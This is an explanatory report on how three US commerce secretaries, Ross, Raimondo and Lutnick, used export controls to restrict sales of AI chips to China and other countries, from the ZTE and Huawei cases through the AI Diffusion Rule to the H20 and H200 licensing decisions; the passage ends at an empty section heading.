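# US Commerce Secretaries Ross, Raimondo and Lutnick on AI Chips and Export Controls

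## What power does a commerce secretary have over chips, and how did Wilbur Ross use it?

The US secretary of commerce oversees the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces American export controls and issues licenses under them. The controls cover commercial goods and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military applications. Advanced computer chips are dual-use, and since 2017 three secretaries have used BIS to decide which foreign companies may buy them: Wilbur Ross (2017–2021), Gina Raimondo (2021–2025) and Howard Lutnick (since February 2025).

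Chips matter to AI policy because they are the part of AI that a government can most easily stop at a border. Ben Buchanan, then a researcher at Georgetown University, explained why at a Senate Banking Committee hearing in July 2019, printed as *Export Control Reform Implementation* (2020). Modern AI systems need data, algorithms and computing power. Companies already guard their data, researchers post their algorithms online, and attempts to control the export of computer code have usually failed. Computing power, however, comes from physical hardware. Buchanan also cited an OpenAI estimate that the computing power used in leading AI systems increased 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018.

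BIS controls exports through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Commerce Control List describes sensitive goods, software and technology that exporters need a license to send to certain countries. The Entity List names organizations that exporters need a license to supply, even with items they could otherwise sell freely, and officials often start from a presumption of denial when they review these applications. BIS can also punish a company with a denial order, which bars it from any transaction subject to the EAR and bars everyone else from joining it in one.

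The 1979 law behind this system expired in 2001, and presidents kept the system running until 2018 by renewing emergency powers every year. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) gave it a permanent legal basis. *Unfinished Business* (Rafaelof, 2021), a staff paper for a congressional commission on China, explains that ECRA also required the government to list and control "emerging and foundational" technologies.

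A secretary shares these powers with other departments. Officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury vote on the Entity List. A majority can add a name, but only a unanimous vote can remove one, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019). Other departments also review license applications, according to GAO (2025), Congress's auditor. The president can also tell the secretary what to do, and Ross's first big case ended that way.

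### The ZTE case

ZTE, China's second-largest telecommunications company, conspired from January 2010 to April 2016 to supply Iranian phone networks with American equipment in breach of the US embargo. It also made 283 illegal shipments to North Korea. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Secretary of Commerce Wilbur L. Ross, Jr. Announces $1.19 Billion Penalty* describes a 13-member team inside ZTE that destroyed records of the Iran business and deleted its own emails every night. BIS had put the company on the Entity List in March 2016, before Ross took office.

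In March 2017 ZTE agreed to pay $1.19 billion. "We are putting the world on notice: the games are over," Ross said. BIS's share was $661 million, about $430 million was criminal fines and forfeiture, and about $101 million went to the Treasury Department. BIS suspended $300 million of its share, so ZTE owed $892 million immediately. BIS could also activate a seven-year denial order if ZTE broke the deal.

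ZTE broke the deal over staff discipline. In letters of November 2016 and July 2017, it had made false statements to BIS about disciplining 39 employees involved in the violations. It had paid full bonuses to employees who took part and had not issued letters of reprimand. The company admitted this on 6 March 2018, only after BIS had asked for documents showing the discipline, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Secretary Ross Announces Activation of ZTE Denial Order*. BIS activated the denial order on 15 April. Richard Majauskas, an acting assistant secretary, signed it, and Ross announced it. The department said the action was unrelated to trade matters then under way.

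As a result, ZTE announced in early May that its major operations had ceased. On 13 May President Trump wrote that he and President Xi of China were working to get the company back into business quickly, because China had lost too many jobs. He added, "Commerce Department has been instructed to get it done!" Trump did this against the advice of American law enforcement and intelligence officials, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2018).

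Commerce announced a new settlement on 7 June. ZTE had to pay $1 billion within 60 days, put another $400 million in escrow within 90, and replace its entire board and senior leadership. For ten years, it also had to host a compliance team that BIS chose and that answered to BIS. A new denial order, again suspended, would remain in place for the same ten years. ZTE paid, and Majauskas ended the ban on 13 July, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018) records.

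Ross defended the deal in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018), arguing that its "three interlocking elements" (the suspended order, the escrow money and the compliance team) would together let the department protect national security. The new terms went well beyond those of 2017 in money and supervision.

Senator Marco Rubio, a Republican, accepted that the deal might stop ZTE from selling to Iran and North Korea, but said it would do nothing against espionage. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, called on Congress to undo Trump's action. The two joined Tom Cotton and Chris Van Hollen in proposing an amendment to restore the penalties and bar federal agencies from buying ZTE equipment. The ban did not return, and a year later Ross called ZTE the most monitored corporation in BIS history.

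A further objection is that the next offender could reasonably discount the threat of a denial order. ZTE's 2017 settlement had also rested on a suspended denial order. BIS activated the order, which brought the company to a standstill, but the department lifted it within three months on the president's instruction. Eric Hirschhorn, who had run BIS under President Obama, said at the Senate Banking Committee hearing that export controls should not be bargained over "along with sales of beef, chicken, soybeans," and that bargaining over their enforcement was worse still. He declined to discuss particular Chinese cases, but he seems to have had ZTE in mind.

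### Huawei, and the chips the Entity List missed

Ross's department instead used the Entity List against Huawei, the world's largest maker of telecommunications equipment. On 16 May 2019, BIS listed Huawei and 68 of its affiliates, including its chip-design arm HiSilicon, across 26 destinations. BIS cited mainly federal charges that Huawei had violated sanctions on Iran and obstructed the investigation. Suppliers now needed a license to send the listed companies any item subject to the EAR, and BIS reviewed applications under a presumption of denial.

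The first exception, a "temporary general license" issued four days later, let companies keep existing Huawei networks and phones running for 90 days. Ross said in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Issues Limited Exemptions on Huawei Products* (2019) that operators needed time to make other arrangements, and he mentioned rural broadband. One trade association estimated that up to a quarter of American rural carriers had Huawei equipment. BIS kept extending the license, and it lasted until August 2020.

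Trump created a second exception after the G20 summit in June 2019, when he directed Commerce to allow some sales to Huawei. Ross (2019), in *Remarks by U.S. Commerce Secretary Wilbur L. Ross*, told exporters at BIS's annual conference that July that Commerce would issue licenses "where there is no threat to U.S. national security." Within that limit, it would try not to hand American companies' revenue to foreign ones. But he also said that Huawei remained on the list and that the presumption of denial still applied. These statements are compatible, but they left exporters to guess which sales Commerce would approve. Senator Sherrod Brown, the Banking Committee's senior Democrat, said a week or so later that security decisions should stay separate from trade, and that the administration seemed to be failing to keep them separate with both ZTE and Huawei.

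The department had come to rely heavily on the Entity List. In the same speech, Ross said it had added 182 companies to the list since the start of 2017, 49 of them Chinese.

The larger gap in the Huawei listing was legal. An Entity List entry restricts only items that are subject to the EAR, and many foreign-made chips were not. For example, HiSilicon could design a phone processor in Shenzhen with American software. A foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs) in Taiwan could then make the processor, partly on American machines, and ship it to Huawei.

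That chip was not subject to the EAR in 2019, so the foundry could ship it without US government permission. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls over Foreign-Made Items* (2020), by the law firm Akin Gump, sets out the tests. The chip was not of American origin, since a Taiwanese factory had made it. A foreign-made item could still fall under the rules if controlled American content made up more than a set share of it, usually 25 percent, but the machines and software that produce a chip do not end up inside it. The remaining test was the foreign direct product rule (FDPR), which covers goods made abroad directly from American technology or software. It traditionally applied only where the United States controlled that technology for national security reasons, and much of what goes into an ordinary chip did not meet that condition.

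Commerce came to see this as evasion. Huawei was undermining the listing, it said in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Addresses Huawei’s Efforts to Undermine Entity List* (2020), by designing chips with American software and ordering them from overseas foundries that used American equipment. On 15 May 2020 BIS extended the FDPR to two kinds of foreign-made goods:

- things that Huawei or a listed affiliate had itself produced or developed, such as a chip design, using specified American technology or software;
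- things that a foreign factory made to Huawei's designs, using equipment that derived from specified American technology.

Either kind needed a license if the seller knew it was headed for Huawei or knew that this was highly probable. The HiSilicon processor now met every condition in the second group. Foundries that had already begun production got 120 days to deliver.

But the May rule covered a chip only if it was made to a Huawei design. If the same foundry made a similar processor for an independent design firm, that firm could sell it to Huawei off the shelf without a license. Public comments on the rule alerted BIS to workarounds like this. They also objected that the rule was unfair to American companies, which did need a license to sell Huawei comparable chips.

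On 17 August 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the design condition. *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) applied the control to a chip from such a factory "no matter from whose design" if the seller knew the chip would go into something Huawei made, bought or ordered, or that Huawei was a party to the deal.

| Chip headed for Huawei | From May 2019 | From May 2020 | From August 2020 |
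|---|---|---|---|
| Made in the United States | License | License | License |
| Made in Taiwan to Huawei's design | No license | License | License |
| Made in Taiwan to another firm's design | No license | No license | License |

The two Taiwanese rows assume a factory with American-derived equipment and a chip with little American content.

Ross said in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to U.S. Technology* (2020) that Huawei had "worked through third parties" to get around the earlier limits. The new rule also extended the restrictions to 38 more Huawei affiliates, many of them cloud-computing businesses, and ended the temporary general license except for work on security flaws. BIS would still consider license applications case by case for items that could support only telecommunications below the 5G level. ArentFox Schiff told clients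 in *BIS Expands the Huawei Foreign Direct Product Rule* (2020) that if they were selling to Huawei legally, the government would keep changing the rules until those sales were illegal.

Closing both routes took fifteen months from the original listing. A rule covering chips made abroad with American tools can apply even to chips that never enter the United States, and Raimondo's department later used this method for AI chips.

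### Controls aimed at AI

In section 1758 of ECRA, Congress called for controls on technologies themselves, regardless of the buyer, in addition to lists of companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began by requesting public comment in November 2018. Its notice, *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018), named 14 broad categories, from biotechnology to hypersonics. The AI category had eleven examples, including neural networks, computer vision, speech recognition and "AI chipsets." The notice imposed no requirements, since BIS was gathering views before any rule. It received 246 responses.

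The one binding control that came out of this period and was plainly about AI was very small. On 6 January 2020 BIS began to require a license for certain software that trains a neural network to analyze satellite images and similar data. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) defined it by four features. The software had to:

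1. let a user pick out objects, such as vehicles or houses, through a graphical interface;
2. standardize the scale, color and rotation of the resulting samples;
3. train the network on them;
4. use the trained network to find matching objects in other images.

A program without any one of these fell outside the control. For software that had all four, the requirement covered every destination except Canada.

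BIS placed the software in a temporary class that lapses after a year unless the bureau renews it, while the government planned to seek matching controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) renewed the control a second time, for a total of three years. As of June 2026, the regulations in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* still gave 6 January 2023 as the expiry date and showed no later renewal, so the software seems to have returned to the large class of goods that need no license for most buyers.

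Accounts differ on how little the wider program achieved. Rafaelof concluded in June 2021 that Commerce had "failed to carry out its responsibilities." BIS issued the first controls it called "emerging technologies" in June 2020. They covered 24 items related to chemical and biological weapons, pathogens and associated equipment, none of which appeared to come from the 14 categories. For "foundational" technologies, BIS had only asked the public how to define the term. Three months after Rafaelof's assessment, BIS's acting head said in *Prepared Statement of Jeremy Pelter* (Pelter, 2021) that the bureau had controlled 37 emerging technologies since ECRA passed, 36 of them together with other countries. Both accounts can be true, since the 37 controls were real but few people who read the 2018 notice would have recognized them as its result. The control on the imagery software appears to be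 the only one about AI.

Pelter gave several reasons for the slow pace. The agencies that fund frontier research are mostly outside the export control system, so BIS had to bring them in. Officials struggled to write precise rules for technologies whose uses were still unclear. Other countries, including China, were often close behind or level, so an American control might only send buyers elsewhere. Pelter cited satellites as a warning. In 1999 the United States put them under stricter rules than its allies used, and within a few years its share of world satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63 percent to 41 percent. The study he cited shows that the decline followed the rules, but not that the rules caused it. ECRA directed BIS to weigh such effects and to prefer controls that other countries shared.

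These reasons for caution are good ones for algorithms but weaker for chips and the machines that make them, which Buchanan identified in 2019 as the most promising target. In 2022, under Raimondo, BIS stopped sorting technologies into "emerging" and "foundational" and began calling them all "Section 1758 technologies," according to Morrison Foerster's *Commerce Department Plan to Nix “Emerging” and “Foundational” Technologies Distinction* (2022). In 2025, GAO still noted concern about how quickly the bureau could identify and control them.

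Ross's department acted much faster through the Entity List, which it used to impose its heaviest restrictions on Chinese AI companies. In October 2019 BIS added 28 organizations over the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. They were the region's Public Security Bureau, 19 police units under it, and eight companies. The companies, listed in Radio Free Asia's *US Blacklists 28 Chinese Entities Citing Rights Abuses in Xinjiang*, included the AI firms SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, the voice-recognition company iFlytek, and the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua.

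Ross said that the government "cannot and will not tolerate the brutal suppression of ethnic minorities within China" (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2019). The department based the listing on human rights, as a matter of foreign policy, and did not claim that the companies' AI was dangerous in itself. The listing also had the same gap as Huawei's. BIS extended the FDPR in 2020 only for Huawei and its affiliates, so a Taiwanese foundry that could no longer freely supply Huawei could still, in many cases, sell the same chip to SenseTime.

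## How did Gina Raimondo restrict AI chips?

Under Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Department extended its restrictions from named companies to all of China. On 7 October 2022, BIS issued a rule that required a license to send the most powerful AI chips to any buyer there, and license applications usually faced a presumption of denial. The chip controls took effect two weeks later.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) also closed the gap that had let Taiwanese foundries keep supplying SenseTime. It extended the foreign direct product rule to 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List, including SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu, iFlytek and Dahua, so supplying them with many foreign-made chips now required a license too.

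Raimondo headed the department, but her officials presented the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) quotes Alan Estevez, the under secretary who ran the bureau, and two assistant secretaries, but not Raimondo.

### The October 2022 rule

A chip came under the new control only if it met both of these conditions:

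- **Processing power:** its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it worked on, came to 4,800 or more.
- **Bandwidth:** it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions.

Multiplying a chip's speed by bit length puts calculations on numbers of different lengths on one scale. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does a chip that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Bandwidth matters because companies train large AI models on thousands of chips at once, and the chips must keep exchanging results.

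BIS also tried to stop China from making such chips itself. Exporters needed a license to send anything subject to the EAR to a Chinese factory if they knew it would help make one of three products:

- processors of the 16- or 14-nanometer generation or below, with modern "non-planar" transistors;
- DRAM (working memory) with a half-pitch, a measure of how tightly the circuits are packed, of 18 nanometers or less;
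- NAND flash (storage) with 128 layers or more.

BIS reviewed license applications for Chinese-owned factories with a presumption of denial, and those for factories owned by multinationals case by case. It also required "U.S. persons," including American citizens and companies, to get a license before helping such a factory, even with goods outside the EAR. An American engineer, for example, now needed a license to service a Japanese machine there.

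BIS gave mainly military reasons for the restrictions. It said China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, plan operations and run autonomous systems. It also cited the surveillance of Chinese citizens. BIS justified covering the whole country by pointing to "military-civil fusion," China's policy of removing barriers between civilian industry and the armed forces. It argued that this policy makes it hard for exporters to tell which goods will end up in military use. That reasoning applies to every Chinese AI company, including those with no military customers.

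This was an interim final rule, which takes legal effect before the public comment period ends. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) avoided the section 1758 process, which had moved slowly under Ross, because it would have required comments first. BIS explained in its update a year later, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment and parts.

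### How Nvidia redesigned its chips

The American company Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, including the A100, which met both conditions. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, according to Nvidia's data sheet, so its score was 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its link to other chips ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia could escape the control by lowering either figure.

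Nvidia made a version for China, the A800, with a slower link that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second, according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune. Nvidia said the chip met the government's "clear test for reduced export control" and that customers could not program it to go faster. That restriction mattered because the rule also covered chips that were "programmable" to reach 600 gigabytes per second. Fudzilla's *Nvidia modifies H100 to sell it to China* cites a Reuters source who said Nvidia then made the H800 from its newer H100 by cutting the link speed roughly in half.

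Slower links between chips made it harder to combine thousands of them, but each chip could still do AI arithmetic as fast as before. Within a year, BIS concluded that chips its controls didn't cover offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models.

### The October 2023 update

On 17 October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the bandwidth condition. CSET, a Georgetown University research center, points out that Nvidia had designed its China chips around that condition. This time Raimondo presented the change herself, saying in BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* that the new rules would "further shut off pathways to evade our restrictions." The chip rule took effect on 17 November.

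BIS now used two measures:

- **Total processing performance (TPP)** = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length
- **Performance density** = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimeters

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform per second. The formula multiplies by 2 because chipmakers conventionally count each step as two operations. The A100's TPP is therefore the same 4,992 as under the old calculation. The area includes only processor circuitry with non-planar transistors.

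BIS added a density test to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a restricted one. If a company split the A100's design into two equal chips, each would have a TPP of 2,496, well below 4,800. But each would also have half the area, so the density would stay the same and BIS could still restrict both chips. The new rule applied this test only to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600, so a company would have to split the design into four to avoid it.

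Chips in the strictest band required a license, with a presumption of denial for China. Sellers of data-center chips in a second, lower band could notify BIS, which had 25 days to decide whether to require a license. Nvidia's technical description gives the A100's area as 826 square millimeters, so the chip's density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.04.

Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20. According to Tom's Hardware's *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around US export bans*, it performs 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2,368. 3DTested's *Nvidia's latest regulation-compliant H20 GPU for China has been delayed* gives its density as 2.9.

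| Test | A100 (TPP 4,992; density 6.04) | H20 (TPP 2,368; density 2.9) |
|---|---|---|
| License: TPP at least 4,800 | Caught | Not caught |
| License: TPP at least 1,600 and density at least 5.92 | Caught | Density too low |
| Notice: TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 and density from 1.6 to below 5.92 | Above this band | TPP too low by 32 |
| Notice: TPP at least 1,600 and density from 3.2 to below 5.92 | Above this band | Density too low |

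The A800 had the same processing power as the A100, so the update restricted it too. The H20 met none of the four tests for restriction, though it came close on two. Three weeks after the announcement, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) wrote in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that Nvidia was "perfectly straddling the line."

They also found that the H20 was over 20 percent faster than the H100 at running language models. A language model repeatedly reads its parameters from memory as it writes an answer, so memory speed often limits how fast it runs. The H20's memory could transfer 4 terabytes per second, compared with about 2 for the best A100, and neither TPP nor density measures memory speed. The update therefore restricted training models much more than using them.

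Raimondo addressed such redesigns at a defense forum in California on 2 December 2023, where she also asked for more money to enforce the controls (Martin, 2023, *‘We cannot let China get these chips’*). She warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular limit and it could still do AI, she would control it the very next day. Nvidia replied that it was talking to the government and following its clear guidelines to offer compliant products. But BIS did not restrict the H20 in the remaining thirteen months of her term, and the decision passed to Lutnick.

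The update also targeted buyers who went through other countries. BIS required licenses for sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world, and for shipments to more countries from which traders might pass chips on. After reading reports that Chinese companies were using restricted chips in data centers abroad, it asked for comments on regulating cloud providers. BIS did not introduce a license requirement aimed at data centers that sell large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies until November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes.

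### Huawei's phone and the December 2024 package

The controls on chipmaking also had a public setback. On 29 August 2023, while Raimondo was visiting China, Huawei began selling a new phone, the Mate 60 Pro. The research firm TechInsights took one apart and found a 7-nanometer processor from SMIC, China's largest foundry. That was much more advanced than the 14-nanometer threshold in the 2022 rule. SMIC made it without the most advanced lithography machines, which the Dutch government did not let their manufacturer, ASML, sell to China.

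Raimondo told a House committee in September that the news had upset her, but that the government had no evidence China could make such chips "at scale." The distinction was fair, because a factory can make a working chip long before it can make millions cheaply. But SMIC's process was soon used for AI chips too. By November, Patel and colleagues described Huawei's Ascend 910B as a 7-nanometer SMIC chip that fell between the A100 and the H100 in performance, and several large Chinese cloud companies were buying it.

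In March 2024 Raimondo said the United States would do "whatever it takes" to keep cutting-edge chips from China and might tighten its rules (Calonzo and Heijmans, 2024, *U.S. will ‘do whatever it takes’ to curb China’s access*). In the next large package of controls, on 2 December 2024, BIS added about 140 organizations to the Entity List and restricted 24 more types of chipmaking equipment. It also restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that supplies data to AI chips fast enough to keep them from sitting idle. Only three companies, two South Korean and one American, made HBM in large volumes, so a Chinese company that could produce its own processors might still lack the memory they needed.

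John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the HBM controls and the listing of some Huawei chip factories. But he argued that the package left loopholes with "no national security justification," and suggested that the chip industry had too much influence over BIS (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar Urges Raimondo to Close Dangerous Loopholes in New Export Control Rules*, 2024).

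### Did the controls slow China down?

Three weeks after the December package, Raimondo told the Wall Street Journal that "trying to hold China back is a fool's errand" (Ward and Fitch 2024, *Raimondo Says Holding Back China in Chips Race Is a ‘Fool’s Errand’*). She was comparing export controls with the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chipmaking, which she said "matters more than export controls." She still thought it important to keep sensitive technology from Beijing, but called the controls "speed bumps." Asia Times quotes her as saying in the interview that the way to beat China was "to stay ahead of them."

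Delaying China can still be worthwhile if a few years' lead matters, and there is good evidence that the controls have hindered it. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS under Lutnick, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. That is very few for a country of China's size, though Kessler was defending his own bureau's policy.

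China also obtained advanced chips despite the controls. DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3, the model behind its breakthrough in early 2025, on 2,048 H800s. Nvidia had designed that chip to pass the 2022 rule, so in this case a badly chosen threshold did more damage than smuggling. Smuggling was also substantial. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that traders smuggled between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. In October 2024, the Taiwanese foundry TSMC told the US government that one of its chips had turned up in a Huawei AI processor, so Huawei's progress relied partly on foreign manufacturing. In November 2026, BIS still cited the risk of diversion when it required licenses for AI chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries.

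Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, went further in May 2025 and called the controls a failure that had spurred Chinese competitors. Chinese companies had more reason to buy Huawei's chips once they could not get Nvidia's best. But Huang had sales to lose, and Beijing had been subsidizing its chip industry heavily since at least 2014, so it is hard to say how much of China's effort the controls caused. The controls seem to have limited China's supply of good chips much more than the skill of its engineers.

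### The AI Diffusion Rule

Raimondo's last major rule dealt with the countries in between. BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before the Biden administration ended. It created a worldwide license requirement for advanced AI chips, as Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) explains, and sorted countries into three tiers:

- **Close allies:** 18 partners, including Japan, Britain, Germany and Taiwan, could import chips almost freely.
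- **Most other countries:** each had a cap of about 790 million TPP through 2027. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so this came to roughly 50,000 of them.
- **Arms-embargoed countries and Macau:** for this group, which includes China, BIS kept its presumption of denial.

Companies could export chips outside the caps in several ways. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) lists three new license exceptions, for companies from allied countries, chip manufacturing, and small orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer a year. Large cloud companies from the United States and its allies could also get a general authorization to build data centers abroad. In return, they had to keep at least 75 percent of their AI computing power in allied countries and no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country.

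The rule also controlled some AI models for the first time. It covered the unpublished weights, the numbers a model learns in training, of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Exporters needed a license to send these weights abroad, and BIS would deny applications by default. An FDPR extended the control to some models trained abroad on chips made with American technology. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without paying for the training, so controlling only chips would have left trained models unprotected.

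Raimondo said that the United States led the world in AI and chip design and had to keep that lead. BIS wanted to spread the benefits of AI while protecting national security, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025). In practice, that meant letting other countries have American AI chips under conditions set by the United States.

Nvidia objected that the rule would weaken American competitiveness and do nothing for security, since the technology it controlled was already common in gaming computers. Oracle, which runs data centers around the world, said the rule would hand most of the global market to Chinese competitors. That argument was weak for the near term, given Kessler's later estimate of Huawei's output, but stronger over a decade. The European Commission complained that the rule split the EU's single market, because only ten of the 27 members were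 in the top tier. Those left out included Poland and Portugal and, outside the EU, Switzerland and Israel.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). But Lutnick's department announced that month that it would not enforce the rule.

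## What did Howard Lutnick change in AI chip exports?

Howard Lutnick, a Wall Street executive, had his Senate confirmation hearing on 29 January 2025, nine days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. At the hearing, he accused DeepSeek of stealing American technology and getting around export controls to buy large numbers of Nvidia chips. He said that if the Chinese wanted to compete, they should "stop using our tools." He also compared export controls without tariffs behind them to a game of whack-a-mole.

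Part of the charge was weak, since until late 2023 Nvidia could legally sell China the H800s that DeepSeek reported using. Within a year, Lutnick's department had also relaxed its tough line, opening the way for China to buy much better chips than Raimondo's final rules allowed. In June 2026 it held off adding more than 100 companies, including DeepSeek, to the Entity List. Rogelberg (2026) attributes that decision to Lutnick in *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*.

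### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Many accounts say that the Trump administration rescinded the rule that month, but the text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS formally removed most of it on 19 November 2026 but kept a license exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the FDPR for advanced chips. Until then, companies could not be sure which provisions still applied, because some restated older BIS guidance. The removal also ended the control on model weights, which BIS had never enforced.

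BIS issued three guidance documents in May 2025. The first warned that anyone using Huawei's Ascend AI chips, anywhere in the world, risked breaking US law, because Huawei had probably made them in violation of the EAR. The second said that companies might need a license to supply chips for training Chinese AI models if they knew the models would serve weapons programs or military intelligence. The third listed warning signs of diversion, such as a new customer with no record of buying advanced chips. All three interpreted existing rules, and none limited how many chips a country could buy, so the administration settled that question in separate deals.

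### The Gulf agreements

Trump toured the Gulf that week. In Saudi Arabia, Nvidia said it would sell several hundred thousand chips over five years to Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, starting with 18,000 GB300s. In Abu Dhabi, the American and Emirati governments announced plans for a five-gigawatt data-center campus.

Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the United Arab Emirates (UAE) import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. A fifth would go to G42, an Emirati AI company, and the rest to American companies building there. By comparison, the AI Diffusion Rule's basic cap was about 50,000 H100s through 2027.

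Trump made these agreements, but Lutnick's department had to license the chip exports, which took months. The UAE had promised to fund American data centers at least as large as those it built at home. In October 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Lutnick wanted the Emirati investments settled before he approved the chips. At about that time, Commerce approved the first licenses for American companies operating in the UAE. In November it authorized G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements.

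That was a small part of what the governments had announced, and chips may be licensed but not yet delivered. In November 2025, Microsoft said it already had the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE under licenses from Raimondo's term, and that new licenses would let it ship the equivalent of 60,400 more.

Critics in both parties objected that China could end up with the chips or the use of them. G42 had worked closely with Huawei before it agreed to remove Chinese equipment as a condition of a partnership with Microsoft. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, replied that people talked as if a smuggler could carry these chips off in a briefcase. They sit in server racks that weigh about two tons, and an inspector can visit a data center and count them.

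This works well against smuggling from a large, well-known site, but it doesn't prevent renting, because a Chinese company can use a chip in Abu Dhabi over the internet while the chip stays where inspectors saw it. BIS did not address renting until November 2026, when it issued a rule that applies in the Gulf as elsewhere. The same rule restored the older license requirement for a group of countries that includes Saudi Arabia and the UAE, so new shipments there still need Commerce's approval.

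The administration also tried to turn such deals into a standing policy. In July 2025, Trump ordered Commerce to set up an American AI exports program, in which groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, models, software and security for foreign buyers. The government can support selected packages with financing and diplomacy, but the companies still need any export licenses that the EAR requires.

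### From the H20 to the H200

Lutnick's department first tightened controls on chip sales to China. On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 there, a chip Nvidia had designed to fall just below Raimondo's limits. The government said it was concerned that the chips could end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for stock it could no longer sell.

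The policy lasted three months. Huang met Trump in July, and on 14 July Nvidia said the government had assured the company that it would grant licenses. Lutnick defended the reversal on CNBC the next day. He said the H20 was only Nvidia's "fourth best" chip and that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. He also said the sales were part of a trade deal in which China would supply rare-earth magnets. Eric Hirschhorn had warned senators in 2019 against bargaining over export controls in this way.

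In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from the newly licensed sales. Trump said he had asked for 20 percent and Huang had talked him down.

Trump made the larger decision on 8 December 2025, when he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the government would take 25 percent of the sales. Lutnick had said two weeks earlier that the decision was the president's. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same processor, so its total processing performance (TPP) is about 15,800, nearly seven times the H20's.

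BIS put the decision into the regulations on 15 January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review if their TPP was below 21,000 and their memory could transfer less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 passes both tests, and the second at last took account of the memory speed that Raimondo's measures had left out. The exporter also had to meet several conditions:

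- making chips for China could not take factory capacity away from American customers;
- shipments of a product to China could not exceed half of its sales in the United States, measured in TPP;
- the Chinese buyer had to have adequate security procedures;
- an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips first.

The testing condition also helped the government collect its money. The chips are made in Taiwan and have to enter the United States for testing before they go to China. Trump put a 25 percent tariff on them when they enter.

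The legal objection to the earlier arrangement helps explain this detour. ECRA forbids the government to charge a fee in connection with a license application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. A company that gives up 15 percent of its revenue to get a license seems to be paying one or the other, even if it agreed to the terms. Nvidia told investors in August 2025 that the government had published no regulation for the revenue share and that such a demand could expose the company to litigation.

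A tariff on imports has a firmer basis in law. A challenger could still argue that the tariff is an export tax in disguise, since the chips enter the country only because BIS requires it. But the companies best placed to sue want the sales.

There is also a policy objection, because a government that earns a quarter of the price has a financial reason, unrelated to security, to approve a license.

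### Do the sales keep China dependent?

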